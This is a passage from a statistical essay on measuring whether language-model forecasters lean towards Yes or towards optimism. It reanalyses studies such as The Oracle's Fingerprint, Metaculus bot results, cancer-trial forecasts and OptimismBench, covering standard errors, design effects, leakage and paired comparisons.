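Because of the factor s, the two formulas measure whether forecasts are too far from 50% or too close to it. The model hedged towards 50% correctly gets an underconfidence of 20 points and an overconfidence of zero. The model that was ten points too high for every shop scores five points on each, because its 70% forecasts were too far from 50% and its 30% forecasts were too close. A Yes-bias can thus appear as an even mixture of overconfidence and underconfidence, and neither figure shows that the forecasts lean towards Yes. Without s, the same formulas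 would give the too-high and too-low parts of the error, and subtracting one from the other would give the mean signed error.

The ordinary ECE is above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model, because chance moves the frequency in each bin away from the forecast and ECE counts every gap as positive. V-ECE also addresses this fault, by fitting a correction to part of the data and measuring how much it helps on the rest. A poor correction can only lower the estimate, so on average V-ECE does not exceed the true error. Berta and colleagues tested it with artificial outcomes drawn from known probabilities, modelled on real classifiers. Most methods that fit and evaluate on the same data overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of the trials, while the versions of V-ECE did so in 13% to 34%.

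### Three older models on 568 Metaculus questions

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports mean signed errors for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on questions that resolved between January 2019 and December 2025 and had at least 20 human forecasters each. Each prompt included a question's title and background and an instruction not to explain the answer.

| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
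|---|---|---|---|
| Mean signed error | +0.118 | +0.071 | +0.140 |
| ECE | 0.115 | 0.079 | 0.149 |
| Brier score | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.182 |
| Square of the mean signed error | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.020 |

All three models overestimated the probability of events on average, by 7 to 14 percentage points. The models tended to err on the same questions, so this is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. The last row, calculated from the first, shows that the average error accounts for little of the Brier score. Even without that error, the models would have scored far worse than Metaculus users, who scored 0.084 on these questions.

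Hedging towards 50% could have produced positive errors like these if most of the events were unlikely. But hedging leaves forecasts of 50% correct, and in the study, events that a model gave about a 50% chance typically happened less than half the time. This suggests a real shift towards Yes, although there may be few forecasts near 50%. Claude's bin from 50% to 60% contained only three questions, all of which resolved Yes.

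GPT-4o's ECE in the table is 0.115, below its mean signed error of 0.118. This is impossible under the usual definition of ECE, which uses the average forecast in each bin. The study's calibration plot places its points at the bin midpoints instead. If the ECE calculation also used midpoints, that would explain the mismatch, and the other two ECEs would be slightly off as well. The mean signed errors are unaffected because they do not depend on bins.

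Leakage is a more serious problem. The study ran the models in 2025 on questions that had resolved as early as 2019, so a model could have learned some of the answers in training. It flagged 154 questions (27%) on which all three models gave the correct answer a probability above 95%. Without them, the Brier scores rise to between 0.212 and 0.248.

The study gives mean signed errors only for the full set, but its figures allow us to calculate bounds for the 414 questions that were not flagged. Each model's error on a flagged question was less than five points in either direction, so the mean signed error on the other questions must have been between 14 and 18 points for GPT-4o, 8 and 12 for Claude, and 17 and 21 for Gemini. The split is imperfect because some flagged questions were probably just easy, and the other 414 still include questions whose answers only one or two models remembered.

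The error also varied by subject. Averaged over the models, it was about 25 points on 24 technology questions and 7 points on 109 geopolitics questions. Metaculus users had overestimated technology events by the same amount before ChatGPT, and the study suggests that the models learned the error from human writing. This is a hypothesis, because the study had only 16 technology questions from that period and five subjects to compare. The study did not label outcomes as good or bad, so its results concern Yes-bias, not outcome optimism.

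### The Metaculus bots of 2024

In the third quarter of 2024, Metaculus compared the median forecast of nine leading bots with that of ten professional forecasters on 113 questions. Events that the bots gave a 29% chance happened 12% of the time. Metaculus described this as a positive bias and suggested a correction that would lower a 30% forecast to 20%.

The bots also hedged. Their forecasts stayed closer to 50%, while the professionals were willing to go below 2% or above 90%. Either overestimation or hedging could explain the figures of 29% and 12%. On the log-odds scale, an intercept of −1.1 with a slope of 1 (overestimation alone) turns 29% into 12%, but so does an intercept of 0 with a slope of 2.2 (hedging alone). The rest of the curve suggests overestimation, because Metaculus reports that it lay noticeably below the diagonal, and hedging alone would have put its upper end above.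 The bots' five worst results against the professionals were also consistent with overestimation. All five were forecasts of 70% to 75% for events that did not happen, though any forecaster's worst results will look bad. Both errors were probably present.

The evidence is limited. Metaculus drew the curve from five equal groups of about 23 questions, so 12% represents roughly three events.

Metaculus also asked linked questions. For example, the chance that the total value of all cryptocurrencies would exceed $1.5 trillion should equal the chance that it would exceed $2 trillion plus the chance that it would fall in between. On questions like these, the bots' probabilities for the two parts added up to 24% more than their probability for the whole, compared with 2% more for the professionals. This result doesn't distinguish a Yes-bias from hedging either, because both raise small probabilities.

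The bots that Metaculus itself entered that season ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so these results don't show how current models behave.

### Cancer trials: an error in the other direction

Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four current models for the probability that a Phase 3 cancer trial would be completed. The main test used 675 trials that started after 2015, of which 75.4% were completed. Each model's average estimate was too low.

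| | Average forecast | Mean signed error | ECE | Too-high part | Too-low part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.658 | −0.096 | 0.096 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.714 | −0.040 | 0.064 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.694 | −0.060 | 0.083 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.673 | −0.081 | 0.219 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The mean signed errors and the last two columns follow from Fezzi's figures, assuming that the ECE uses the average forecast in each bin. The last two columns are needed because hedging could also explain a negative mean error. With a base rate of 75%, a model that pulls its forecasts towards 50% will be too low on average, but it will also be too high on the trials to which it gives a low chance of finishing. Claude's too-high part is zero, so its average forecast was too low or correct in every bin, which is a No-bias. GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly fit the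 same pattern.

DeepSeek's forecasts, by contrast, are mainly too extreme, with a smaller lean towards No. It answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials, and many of the 0s and many of the 100s were wrong.

Every question was about trial completion, so if completion counts as good, the bias toward No is also pessimism about outcomes, and the test cannot separate the two. Completion is also not the same as success. In Fezzi's full dataset, efficacy or futility is the stated reason for stopping in only 16% of the stopped trials, while problems with recruiting patients are the stated reason in 28%.

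Leakage also affects these figures. For example, the registry's enrolment field reveals the outcome because, for a stopped trial, it records only the patients who had joined before it stopped. The median was 96 patients in stopped trials and 296 in completed ones. When Fezzi removed this field, the ECEs of Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini hardly changed, so the field does not explain their miscalibration.

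The models' memory of the trials may explain part of the error. Fezzi gave them the design of each trial without its title, enrolment or registry number, and they returned the exact registry number for between 43% and 69% of the trials. They also recalled outcomes, but their errors leaned towards termination. Of the trials that a model remembered as terminated, between 30% (Claude) and 53% (DeepSeek) had been completed. Such false memories would lower the forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* assumes that leaked answers only push a model towards perfect calibration and so make a measured bias too small. That holds when the model remembers correctly, but memories that are wrong mostly in one direction can create a bias.

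Fezzi also tested 136 trials that reached a final status after GPT-5.5's training data ended. On these trials, without the enrolment field, the models' AUCs fell from 0.72–0.90 to 0.57–0.72. The average forecasts in the table come from the older trials, so they may not represent the models' forecasts for trials whose outcomes were not in their training data.

### Correcting the forecasts to test the diagnosis

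If a researcher has identified the error correctly, removing it should improve forecasts that weren't used to identify it. Platt scaling uses the fitted line to correct the error, replacing each forecast f with the probability whose log-odds are α + β × logit(f). Fezzi split the trials in half and corrected each half with the line fitted to the other, so no trial influenced its own correction.

| | Brier score before | Brier score after | Improvement | Square of the mean signed error |
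|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.101 | 0.091 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.129 | 0.123 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.130 | 0.125 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.223 | 0.148 | 0.075 | 0.007 |

The last column gives the largest improvement possible from adding one constant to all of a model's forecasts. For Claude, this is nearly all of the improvement, which supports the diagnosis of a uniform shift towards No. For DeepSeek, it is less than a tenth, and the rest comes from moving answers of 0 and 100 towards the middle. The correction took DeepSeek from worse than a constant forecast of the base rate, which scores 0.185, to clearly better. Its AUC barely changed, because the correction preserves the order of the forecasts within each half. DeepSeek could already tell likely trials from unlikely ones, but the probabilities it gave them were poorly calibrated.

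The intercept and slope of the correction would also show which error Metaculus corrected when it recalibrated its bots and obtained an improvement of 0.016. An intercept well below 0 and a slope near 1 would indicate a Yes-bias, while an intercept near 0 and a slope far from 1 would indicate forecasts that were hedged or too extreme.

A correction for the wrong error can improve the score on one set of questions and worsen it on another. The model that gave 30% and 70% to events with chances of 10% and 90% had a mean signed error of +12 points. Subtracting 12 points from every forecast improves its Brier score from 0.130 to 0.116. But on a set where 80 events are likely and 20 are unlikely, the forecasts are already 12 points too low on average, and the same correction worsens the score from 0.130 to 0.173. Platt scaling with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 2.6 brings the score to 0.090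 on both sets, because it corrects the model's tendency to give forecasts too close to 50%.

A model's error can differ between subjects, so even an accurate measurement of it on one subject may not apply to another. The correction that Metaculus suggested in 2024 lowers forecasts, and it would have further lowered the forecasts for the cancer trials, which were already too low. The base rate can also change within a subject. In Fezzi's data, 84.2% of the trials that started by 2015 were completed, 8.8 points more than among the newer trials. Logistic regression makes the average corrected forecast equal the base rate of the questions used for fitting, so a correction fitted to the older trials could have turned the models' No-bias into a Yes-bias on the newer trials.

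Some corrections do not use outcomes. For example, averages of several people's forecasts are often too close to 50%, and a common remedy is to move them further from 50% by multiplying their log-odds by a fixed number. Peker and Wilkening (2024), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, warn that this may be a problem when the forecasters share a biased starting point. If a group gives 60% to events that happen 45% of the time, doubling the log-odds raises the forecast to 69%, and the error grows from 15 points to 24.

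## How many questions are needed

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster rarely has a mean signed error of exactly zero. Suppose 100 shops each have a 60% chance of making a profit online, and a model correctly estimates this. The number that make a profit will usually fall between 50 and 70. If 54 do, the forecasts will look six points too high even though they were correct. Before calling an error a bias, a researcher has to know how large an error could arise by chance alone.

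### The standard error of the mean signed error

The error on a single question is large even when the forecast is good. A forecast of 60% has an error of −40 points if the event happens and +60 points if it doesn't.

Let s be the standard deviation of the errors f − y, a measure of how widely they spread around their mean. The variance is s². When n errors are independent, their variances add up, so their sum has variance n × s². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves s²/n. The standard deviation of the average, called its standard error, is therefore

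standard error = s / √n

The true error is the error that an unlimited supply of similar questions would give. In about 95% of samples, the measured error lies within 1.96 standard errors of it.

Few papers report s, but it follows from two figures that many do report. The average of (f − y)² is the Brier score, and a variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so

s² = Brier score − (mean signed error)²

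For the three models in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, this gives s values of 0.41, 0.39 and 0.40. If the 568 questions are independent, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and the models' errors of 7 to 14 points are four to eight standard errors from zero. The average error of 25 points on 24 technology questions is much less certain. Its standard error is about eight points, so the true figure could be from roughly 10 to 40 points.

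### Sample sizes for 80% power

By the usual convention, a researcher reports a bias only if the measured error is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. An unbiased model then has a 5% chance of appearing biased. Power is the chance of detecting a bias that really exists. If the true bias is exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all samples fall short of the threshold and the power is only 50%. To reach 80%, the true bias has to be another 0.84 standard errors from zero, or 2.80 in total. Solving for n gives the number of questions needed to detect a bias of size δ:

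n = (2.80 × s / δ)²

| True bias | Questions needed if s = 0.4 | Questions needed if s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 125 | 70 |
| 5 points | 500 | 280 |
| 2 points | 3,100 | 1,800 |

An s of 0.3 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.09, close to what superforecasters achieve. Better forecasts reduce the noise but cannot eliminate it, because even someone who knew every true probability would not know the outcomes.

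A test with 100 questions has a good chance of missing a five-point bias. If the result is not significant, researchers should report the interval, which will extend about eight points on either side of the estimate, and not conclude that the model is unbiased.

### Forecasts that share an outcome

The n in these formulas counts independent questions, not forecasts. Asking a model the same question thirty times produces thirty forecasts but only one outcome, and the outcome causes most of the noise. Suppose s is 0.4 and a model's answers to the same question vary with a standard deviation of ten points. This variation contributes 0.01 of the total variance of 0.16. Averaging over an unlimited number of runs removes it and lowers s from 0.40 to 0.39, so the standard error on 100 questions falls from 4.0 points to 3.9.

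Repeated runs help more in tests of accuracy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which they can remove up to two thirds of the variance, because most of the noise comes from the model's own randomness. Miller advises against lowering the temperature (the setting that controls this randomness) to get the same effect, since that can change the answers themselves.

Different questions can also depend on the same event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) gives the example of a forecaster in September 2024 predicting political and economic events of 2025, many of which depend on who wins the US presidential election. A model that expects the wrong candidate to win may give probabilities that are too high on dozens of questions at once, and a researcher who counts those questions separately will mistake one bad guess for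 a consistent bias.

The loss depends on the number of questions per event, m, and on the correlation ρ between the errors of questions about the same event. A set of N questions is worth only

N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. The denominator is called the design effect. With 500 questions in 100 groups of five and a ρ of 0.25, the design effect is 2 and the set is worth 250 questions. Detecting a five-point bias would take about 1,000 such questions instead of 500. Adding more questions about the same 100 events has a limit too, because the set can never be worth more than 100 / 0.25 = 400 independent questions.

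In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured this effect on maths and programming tests. When 100 school maths problems came from 100 different templates, the score varied between samples with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When they came from ten templates with ten variants each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Programming tasks from the same software project were much less alike than maths problems from the same template, with a typical correlation of about 0.03. The value of ρ for forecasting questions therefore has to be estimated from data.

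Asking several questions about the same event can also reduce the noise. Paleka and colleagues describe 100 questions that each ask whether a particular cardinal will become pope. Exactly one will resolve Yes, so the base rate is 1% whoever wins, and the mean signed error can be calculated as soon as the model has answered. Complementary pairs, which the next section covers, remove outcome noise in the same way.

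### Clustered standard errors and the bootstrap

If a model answered each question several times, the researcher should first average those answers, so that each question contributes one error. The next step is to put questions that one event could decide into the same group, or cluster. For each cluster, let T be the sum of its errors after subtracting the overall mean error from each. Miller's clustered standard error is then

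clustered standard error = √(sum of T² over all clusters) / n

When errors within a cluster are in the same direction, T is large and the standard error grows, but it shrinks when they cancel. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, about three times the 0.44 points obtained by treating the questions as independent.

A bootstrap does the same job by simulation. From a set with 100 clusters, the researcher draws 100 clusters at random, allowing repeats, keeps all the questions in each, and computes the mean signed error. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. If the questions are independent, each one is its own cluster. The researcher should never draw single runs or rewordings. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026)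 resamples whole questions to avoid this, and cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

Neither method works with very few clusters. When Qiu drew 40 programming tasks from two software projects, the 95% bootstrap interval contained the true score only 53% of the time, and with a single project it never did. Estimating ρ from earlier results and multiplying the ordinary interval's width by the square root of the design effect brought the share of intervals containing the true score back to about 95%. For forecasts, Paleka and colleagues recommend several separate test periods with different starting dates, so that an event such as an election can affect only one of them.

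### A claim based on 31 outcomes

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, reported one of the best-known findings of a Yes-bias. Between October 2023 and January 2024, they asked twelve models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to forecast 31 Metaculus questions. Nobody knew the answers yet, so the models could not have learned them in training. Each model answered each question up to three times, producing 1,007 forecasts in total. The average forecast was a 57.35% chance of Yes, but only 14 of the 31 questions (45%) resolved Yes. The paper suggests that the models have an acquiescence bias, the tendency of survey respondents to agree with statements regardless of their content.

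As evidence, the paper reports that the average forecast was significantly above 50%, with a t-value of 86.20. A t-value is the difference, here 7.35 points, divided by its standard error. The forecasts had a standard deviation of 20.93 points, so the standard error is 20.93 / √1,007 = 0.66 and the t-value should be 7.35 / 0.66, or about 11. Comparing forecasts on a scale of 0 to 100 with 0.5 instead of 50 gives the printed figure, which suggests a mix-up of units. The 86.20 figure appears in both the preprint and the version that *Science Advances* published in November 2024.

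A t-value of 11 would still be overwhelming evidence, but only that these models tend to give numbers above 50% on these questions, which would be correct if most of the events happened. A test for bias has to compare the forecasts with the outcomes, and there are only 31 outcomes. If each outcome is a random draw with a 45% chance of Yes, their average has a standard error of √(0.45 × 0.55 / 31), or 8.9 points, so the gap of 12.2 points is 1.4 standard errors. The formula based on the Brier score, which was 0.20 for the models' median forecast, gives a standard error of 7.7 points, so the gap is 1.6 standard errors. With either method, an unbiased group of models would show a gap at least this large more than one time in ten, and the 95% interval runs from slightly below zero to almost 30 points.

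Even these figures assume that the 31 questions are independent, but the list that Schoenegger and colleagues published includes at least five about the war between Israel and Hamas, two about the Red Sea and two about Delhi's air. The models may well have had a Yes-bias, and 12 points is similar to what *The Oracle's Fingerprint* later found on many more questions. But with 31 questions, a bias would have to be about 20 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

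### What a second model adds

Testing more models on the same questions does little to solve this problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found pairwise correlations of 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74 between the signed errors of its three models, an average of 0.77. The design-effect formula also applies with models in place of questions. Two models with a correlation of 0.77 provide as much information as 2 / 1.77 = 1.13 independent ones, and three provide as much as 1.18. For estimating the models' average bias, 568 questions answered by three models therefore provide about as much information as 670 questions answered by one.

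The study interprets the correlation as a sign that the models share failure modes. That may be true, but the correlation alone doesn't prove it, because both models' errors are calculated from the same outcome. If one forecaster always answers 40% and another always answers 60%, their errors have a correlation of 1, even though they share no reasoning. The cause of the correlation doesn't matter for measuring bias, since adding a second model cannot average away noise that it shares with the first.

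Shared errors also appear when the answers are not probabilities. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked fifteen open models for rough estimates of quantities. Thirty answers from one model were worth about 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models about 1.65. The models' average errors all went in the same direction, so combining models did not reduce the bias. Combining stronger models may help even less. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more highly correlated errors, even across different companies and architectures.

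### Comparing two models on the same questions

The shared outcome becomes an advantage when the aim is to find out which of two models gives higher forecasts. On each question, the difference between the errors of models A and B is

(f_A − y) − (f_B − y) = f_A − f_B

The outcome cancels, so the difference in mean signed error is the difference between the average forecasts, which a researcher can calculate before any question has resolved. The only remaining uncertainty is whether other questions would show the same difference.

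In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, GPT-4o's mean signed error was 4.7 points higher than Claude's. If each model had answered its own set of 568 questions, this difference would have a standard error of 2.4 points and would only just be significant. Because both answered the same questions and their errors had a correlation of 0.82, the standard error is 1.0 point and the difference is more than four standard errors from zero. Without the pairing, the study would have needed more than five times as many questions for the same precision. But the comparison shows only that GPT-4o gave higher forecasts than Claude. We still need the outcomes, which are noisy, to judge which model was closer to the truth.

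For differences in the Brier score, the outcome cancels only partly, but pairing still helps. *ForecastBench* (2024) reports a score of 0.096 for superforecasters (95% interval 0.076 to 0.116) and 0.121 for the general public (0.101 to 0.141). The intervals overlap, yet the paired comparison gave a p-value below 0.001.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined 40 accuracy comparisons on a public leaderboard and found that pairing typically cut the number of questions needed by a factor of 2.15. Kotawala also warns that several common calculators give the sample size for each of two separate groups, so multiplying their result by 1 − ρ to allow for pairing gives only half the questions required. For example, distinguishing accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation (ρ) of 0.3 takes 1,028 questions, but this shortcut gives 515.

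## Asking for an event and its opposite

When two models answer the same question, the outcome cancels from the difference between their errors. It also cancels when one model estimates both an event and its opposite. Suppose a student's real chance of passing an exam is q percent. A model puts the chance of passing at q plus an error e₁ and, in a separate conversation, puts the chance of failing at 100 − q plus an error e₂. Adding the two answers and subtracting 100 gives

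(q + e₁) + (100 − q + e₂) − 100 = e₁ + e₂

The real chance cancels out, so the researcher can calculate the sum of the two errors without waiting for the exam. Half of this sum is the model's average error per question.

Hedging does not change the sum of the two answers. If a model raises a 20% chance to 30% and lowers the opposite 80% to 70%, its answers still add up to 100%. This is an advantage over the mean signed error, which hedging can raise or lower. But errors of +10 points on passing and −10 points on failing also cancel, so the next section discusses whether the method measures optimism at all.

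### Earlier consistency checks

Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked four models, including GPT-4, about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England in 2025. They combined the answers into expressions that must equal zero, for example

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

Expressions with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms came out near zero. Those with more added terms, like this one, came out further from zero. People show the same pattern, and a pull towards 50% could explain it. If a model turns every probability x into 0.8x + 0.1, each answer contains an extra 0.1, and one of these is left over in the expression above after the others cancel. An event and its opposite would still sum to 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, so this pull can't explain a sum that differs from 100%.

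Cho and Koshiyama describe Zhu and Griffiths's work as measuring inconsistency but not its direction. The expressions in that work do have a sign, but it depends on how many terms each one adds and subtracts. Zhu and Griffiths did not ask for the probability of "not A" on its own, and they did not separate good events from bad ones.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested the sum directly, as one of ten logical checks. They scored a violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For forecasts a and b of an event and its opposite, the score is

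−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

The score doesn't distinguish forecasts that sum to 110% from forecasts that sum to 90%. Forecasts of 50% and 60% score 0.01, the threshold for failing the check, and so do forecasts of 50% and 40%.

OpenAI's o1-mini failed this check on 58% of the pairs built from forecasting platforms and 52% of those built from news articles. It also failed 56% and 53%, respectively, of the checks in which the second question only paraphrased the first. Many of its failures may therefore come from sensitivity to wording or from random variation rather than from a lean in one direction. Such variation always raises an unsigned score but tends to cancel out in a signed average.

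The check is also an unreliable measure of accuracy. Models with larger violations tended to have worse Brier scores on the platform questions (a correlation of 0.60) but better ones on the news questions (−0.36).

### How OptimismBench works

OptimismBench keeps the sign. It has 60 scenarios, ten in each of six domains: everyday life, academic life, projects, business, public policy and health habits. Each scenario comes with two questions that differ as little as possible, such as the probability that a student passes an exam and the probability that the student does not. The score for a pair is

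Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

and a model's Skew is the average over its pairs. In one example, GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing, which is a Skew of −8. Cho and Koshiyama call a positive Skew optimistic and a negative one pessimistic.

The instructions tell the model to answer as an outside observer and to ignore whether an outcome would be good or bad. The model gives one or two sentences of reasoning with each estimate. Each model answered every question 5 to 10 times, usually at a temperature of 0.7.

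The two questions have to go in separate conversations, because a model with its first answer in context can subtract it from 100. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, asked GPT-5 for the chance that each candidate would win various states in the 2020 US presidential election. The sum of its answers for the two candidates differed from 100% by an average of 0.004 points, compared with 25 points for people. But GPT-5 answered the six questions about single states first, with its seven most recent answers in context, so its earlier answer about the other candidate was always available. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested the effect of asking questions together on the open model GPT-OSS-120B, using questions about share prices. Putting an event and its opposite in the same query made the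 answers more consistent, and asking all fourteen questions at once removed nearly all the inconsistency.

Cho and Koshiyama wrote the scenarios so that reasonable estimates would lie between 20% and 80%, then applied two filters. They replaced scenarios on which the models' estimates barely differed (a standard deviation below 3 points). They also reviewed the wording of pairs whose two answers had a sum that differed from 100 by more than 20 points on average. The second filter uses the quantity the benchmark measures, so it may have made the final Skews smaller.

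They also drop answers of exactly 50, treating them as refusals. These made up 2% to 30% of answers, depending on the model. But 50 is a natural answer to a scenario that is meant to be uncertain, and a model that gives 50 for both success and failure is consistent. Dropping such pairs moves the average away from zero, though only slightly. Including the 50s changes each model's Skew by at most 1.3 points and never reverses its sign.

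As a control, the benchmark includes 15 items with a known probability. Some give the rate in the text, such as a graduate programme that admits 25% of applicants, and others need simple arithmetic, such as the chance that a card is a heart. Every model had a Skew of zero on these items. The models can therefore use the scale and handle the reversed question when they have a number to subtract from 100. The control does not test how well they handle the reversal when they must estimate the number themselves.

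### Fourteen positive and two negative scores

| Model | Skew | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-flash | +16.6 | +13.6 to +19.7 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +13.1 | +10.6 to +15.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +13.1 | +10.9 to +15.3 |
| Mistral Large | +12.2 | +9.5 to +14.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | +11.2 | +9.0 to +13.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +10.3 | +8.4 to +12.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | +10.0 | +8.2 to +11.8 |
| Mistral Small | +9.6 | +6.6 to +12.6 |
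| Qwen3-Next-80B | +9.6 | +6.9 to +12.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +6.3 | +4.4 to +8.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +6.1 | +3.2 to +9.1 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | +5.1 | +3.4 to +6.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | +5.0 | +2.6 to +7.5 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | +4.2 | +2.1 to +6.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −5.1 | −6.7 to −3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.7 | −9.5 to −6.0 |

None of the intervals includes zero. The two models that Cho and Koshiyama label pessimistic are both larger models from Anthropic.

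The intervals are narrow because outcome noise cancels out. GPT-5.4's Skew is known to within 1.8 points, so its average error per question on these scenarios is known to within 0.9 points. A researcher would need more than 7,000 independent resolved questions to measure average error that precisely from outcomes, assuming a typical error spread of 0.4. But the intervals cover only the uncertainty from using 60 scenarios of this kind, and do not show whether the same Skew would appear on questions someone else wrote.

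The models differed most on the health scenarios, where Skew was +19.9 for GPT-5.4-mini and −10.2 for Sonnet. Cho and Koshiyama write that answers about whether a person will keep exercising differ by 30 points between models. But Skew adds two errors together, so a 30-point gap in Skew means that the answers differ by an average of 15 points per question.

Fourteen of the sixteen models, plus three others, answered in English, Korean, Chinese, Spanish, Arabic and Russian, and no model's Skew changed sign between languages. The size of the Skew did vary for some models. Mistral Small's, for example, was +9.6 in English and +20.1 in Chinese.

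Cho and Koshiyama say that the variance between models is 4.7 times the variance between languages, but this figure is a ratio of standard deviations, 7.2 points to 1.5. The ratio of variances is about 22. They also report that the average Skew ranges from +5.0 to +6.4 across languages, but the averages in their table range from +6.5 to +8.1.

### Base models and chat models

A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and give helpful answers, which produces the chat version. Cho and Koshiyama compared the two versions to see whether this later training changes Skew.

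| Model | Base | Chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
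| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Skew fell in all five Qwen pairs and rose in all four Llama pairs. If a rise and a fall were equally likely, the chance of five falls would be 1 in 32 and the chance of four rises 1 in 16, which are the p-values Cho and Koshiyama report. Both double if a shared shift in either direction would have counted as a pattern, and neither is then below the usual 5% threshold. Models in the same family also have similar training, so the pairs are not independent. The size of the shifts is more persuasive than their shared direction, because most are far larger than the sampling error in the main results.

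The shifts are harder to interpret. The paper's introduction says Qwen's later training reduced the bias in all five pairs, but the chat versions of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B have a Skew further from zero than their base versions. It says Llama's training increased optimism, but three of the four base models had a negative Skew, and one of these, Llama-3.2-1B, moved much closer to zero, from −33.7 to +7.3.

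A base model may also not understand the task. The Llama-3.2-1B base model's two answers added up to only 66 on average, which could equally reflect pessimism or a failure to treat the numbers as probabilities. Many replies were also unusable because they lacked an answer in the required format. Only 58% to 63% of replies from the two Llama-3.1 base models contained one, as did only 11% from the Mistral base model. Cho and Koshiyama report that Llama's formatting failures were unrelated to whether the question was about success or failure, and they treat the Mistral result as a pilot.

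Among the sixteen models in the main comparison, only Anthropic's larger models are pessimistic, but some models outside it also have negative scores. In the chat column, two small Qwen models have far more negative scores than either Claude model. Qwen3-32B, one of the three models added for the language comparison, scored slightly below zero in all six languages.

### Changing the prompt and warning the model

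The sign also stayed the same under several changes to the set-up. It did not change with shorter or longer instructions in any of the six combinations of model and task that Cho and Koshiyama tried. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed the Skew of four models by at most 0.8 points.

Another test changed the subject of the scenario from "a person" to "you" or "a close friend". The effect was below two points in both models tested, and Cho and Koshiyama conclude that the models are not trying to please the user. This is fairly weak evidence, because the user in these prompts never expresses a hope or an opinion. When Andrews and Sarkar added the line "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" to their share-price questions, GPT-OSS-120B's answers became much less consistent. Their measure doesn't show which way the answers moved.

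Cho and Koshiyama also added one favourable or unfavourable sentence to a scenario, such as a founder's ten years of experience in the industry or lack of any start-up experience. Estimates for the two versions differed by 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Sonnet. A change in the estimate is reasonable here, since experience is evidence about whether a start-up will succeed, but neither model's Skew changed sign.

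In the last test, GPT-5.4's prompt included a warning that AI systems often overestimate the probability of good outcomes and underestimate that of bad ones, and an instruction to correct for this. The model's average estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0. Cho and Koshiyama compare this fall with the model's Skew of +10.0 and conclude that the warning removed about a third of the bias.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because an average estimate is not a Skew. If the average covers equal numbers of success and failure questions, then

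Skew = 2 × average estimate − 100

and an average of 49.5 means a Skew of −1, not +10. A Skew of +10 needs an average of 55, which matches the figures of 54.2 for success and 55.5 for failure that the appendix gives for GPT-5.4. The 49.5 therefore probably comes from a different set of questions.

Suppose instead that the 3.5-point fall is only in the success estimates. If the failure estimates did not change, Skew fell by 3.5 points, about a third of 10. If they also fell by 3.5 points, Skew fell by 7. But the model was instructed to give higher estimates for bad outcomes. If it raised them by 3.5 points, Skew did not change, even though the model followed the instruction exactly. To measure the warning's effect, a test would have to report the average success and failure estimates separately, before and after the warning.

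### Recommendations, risks and opportunities

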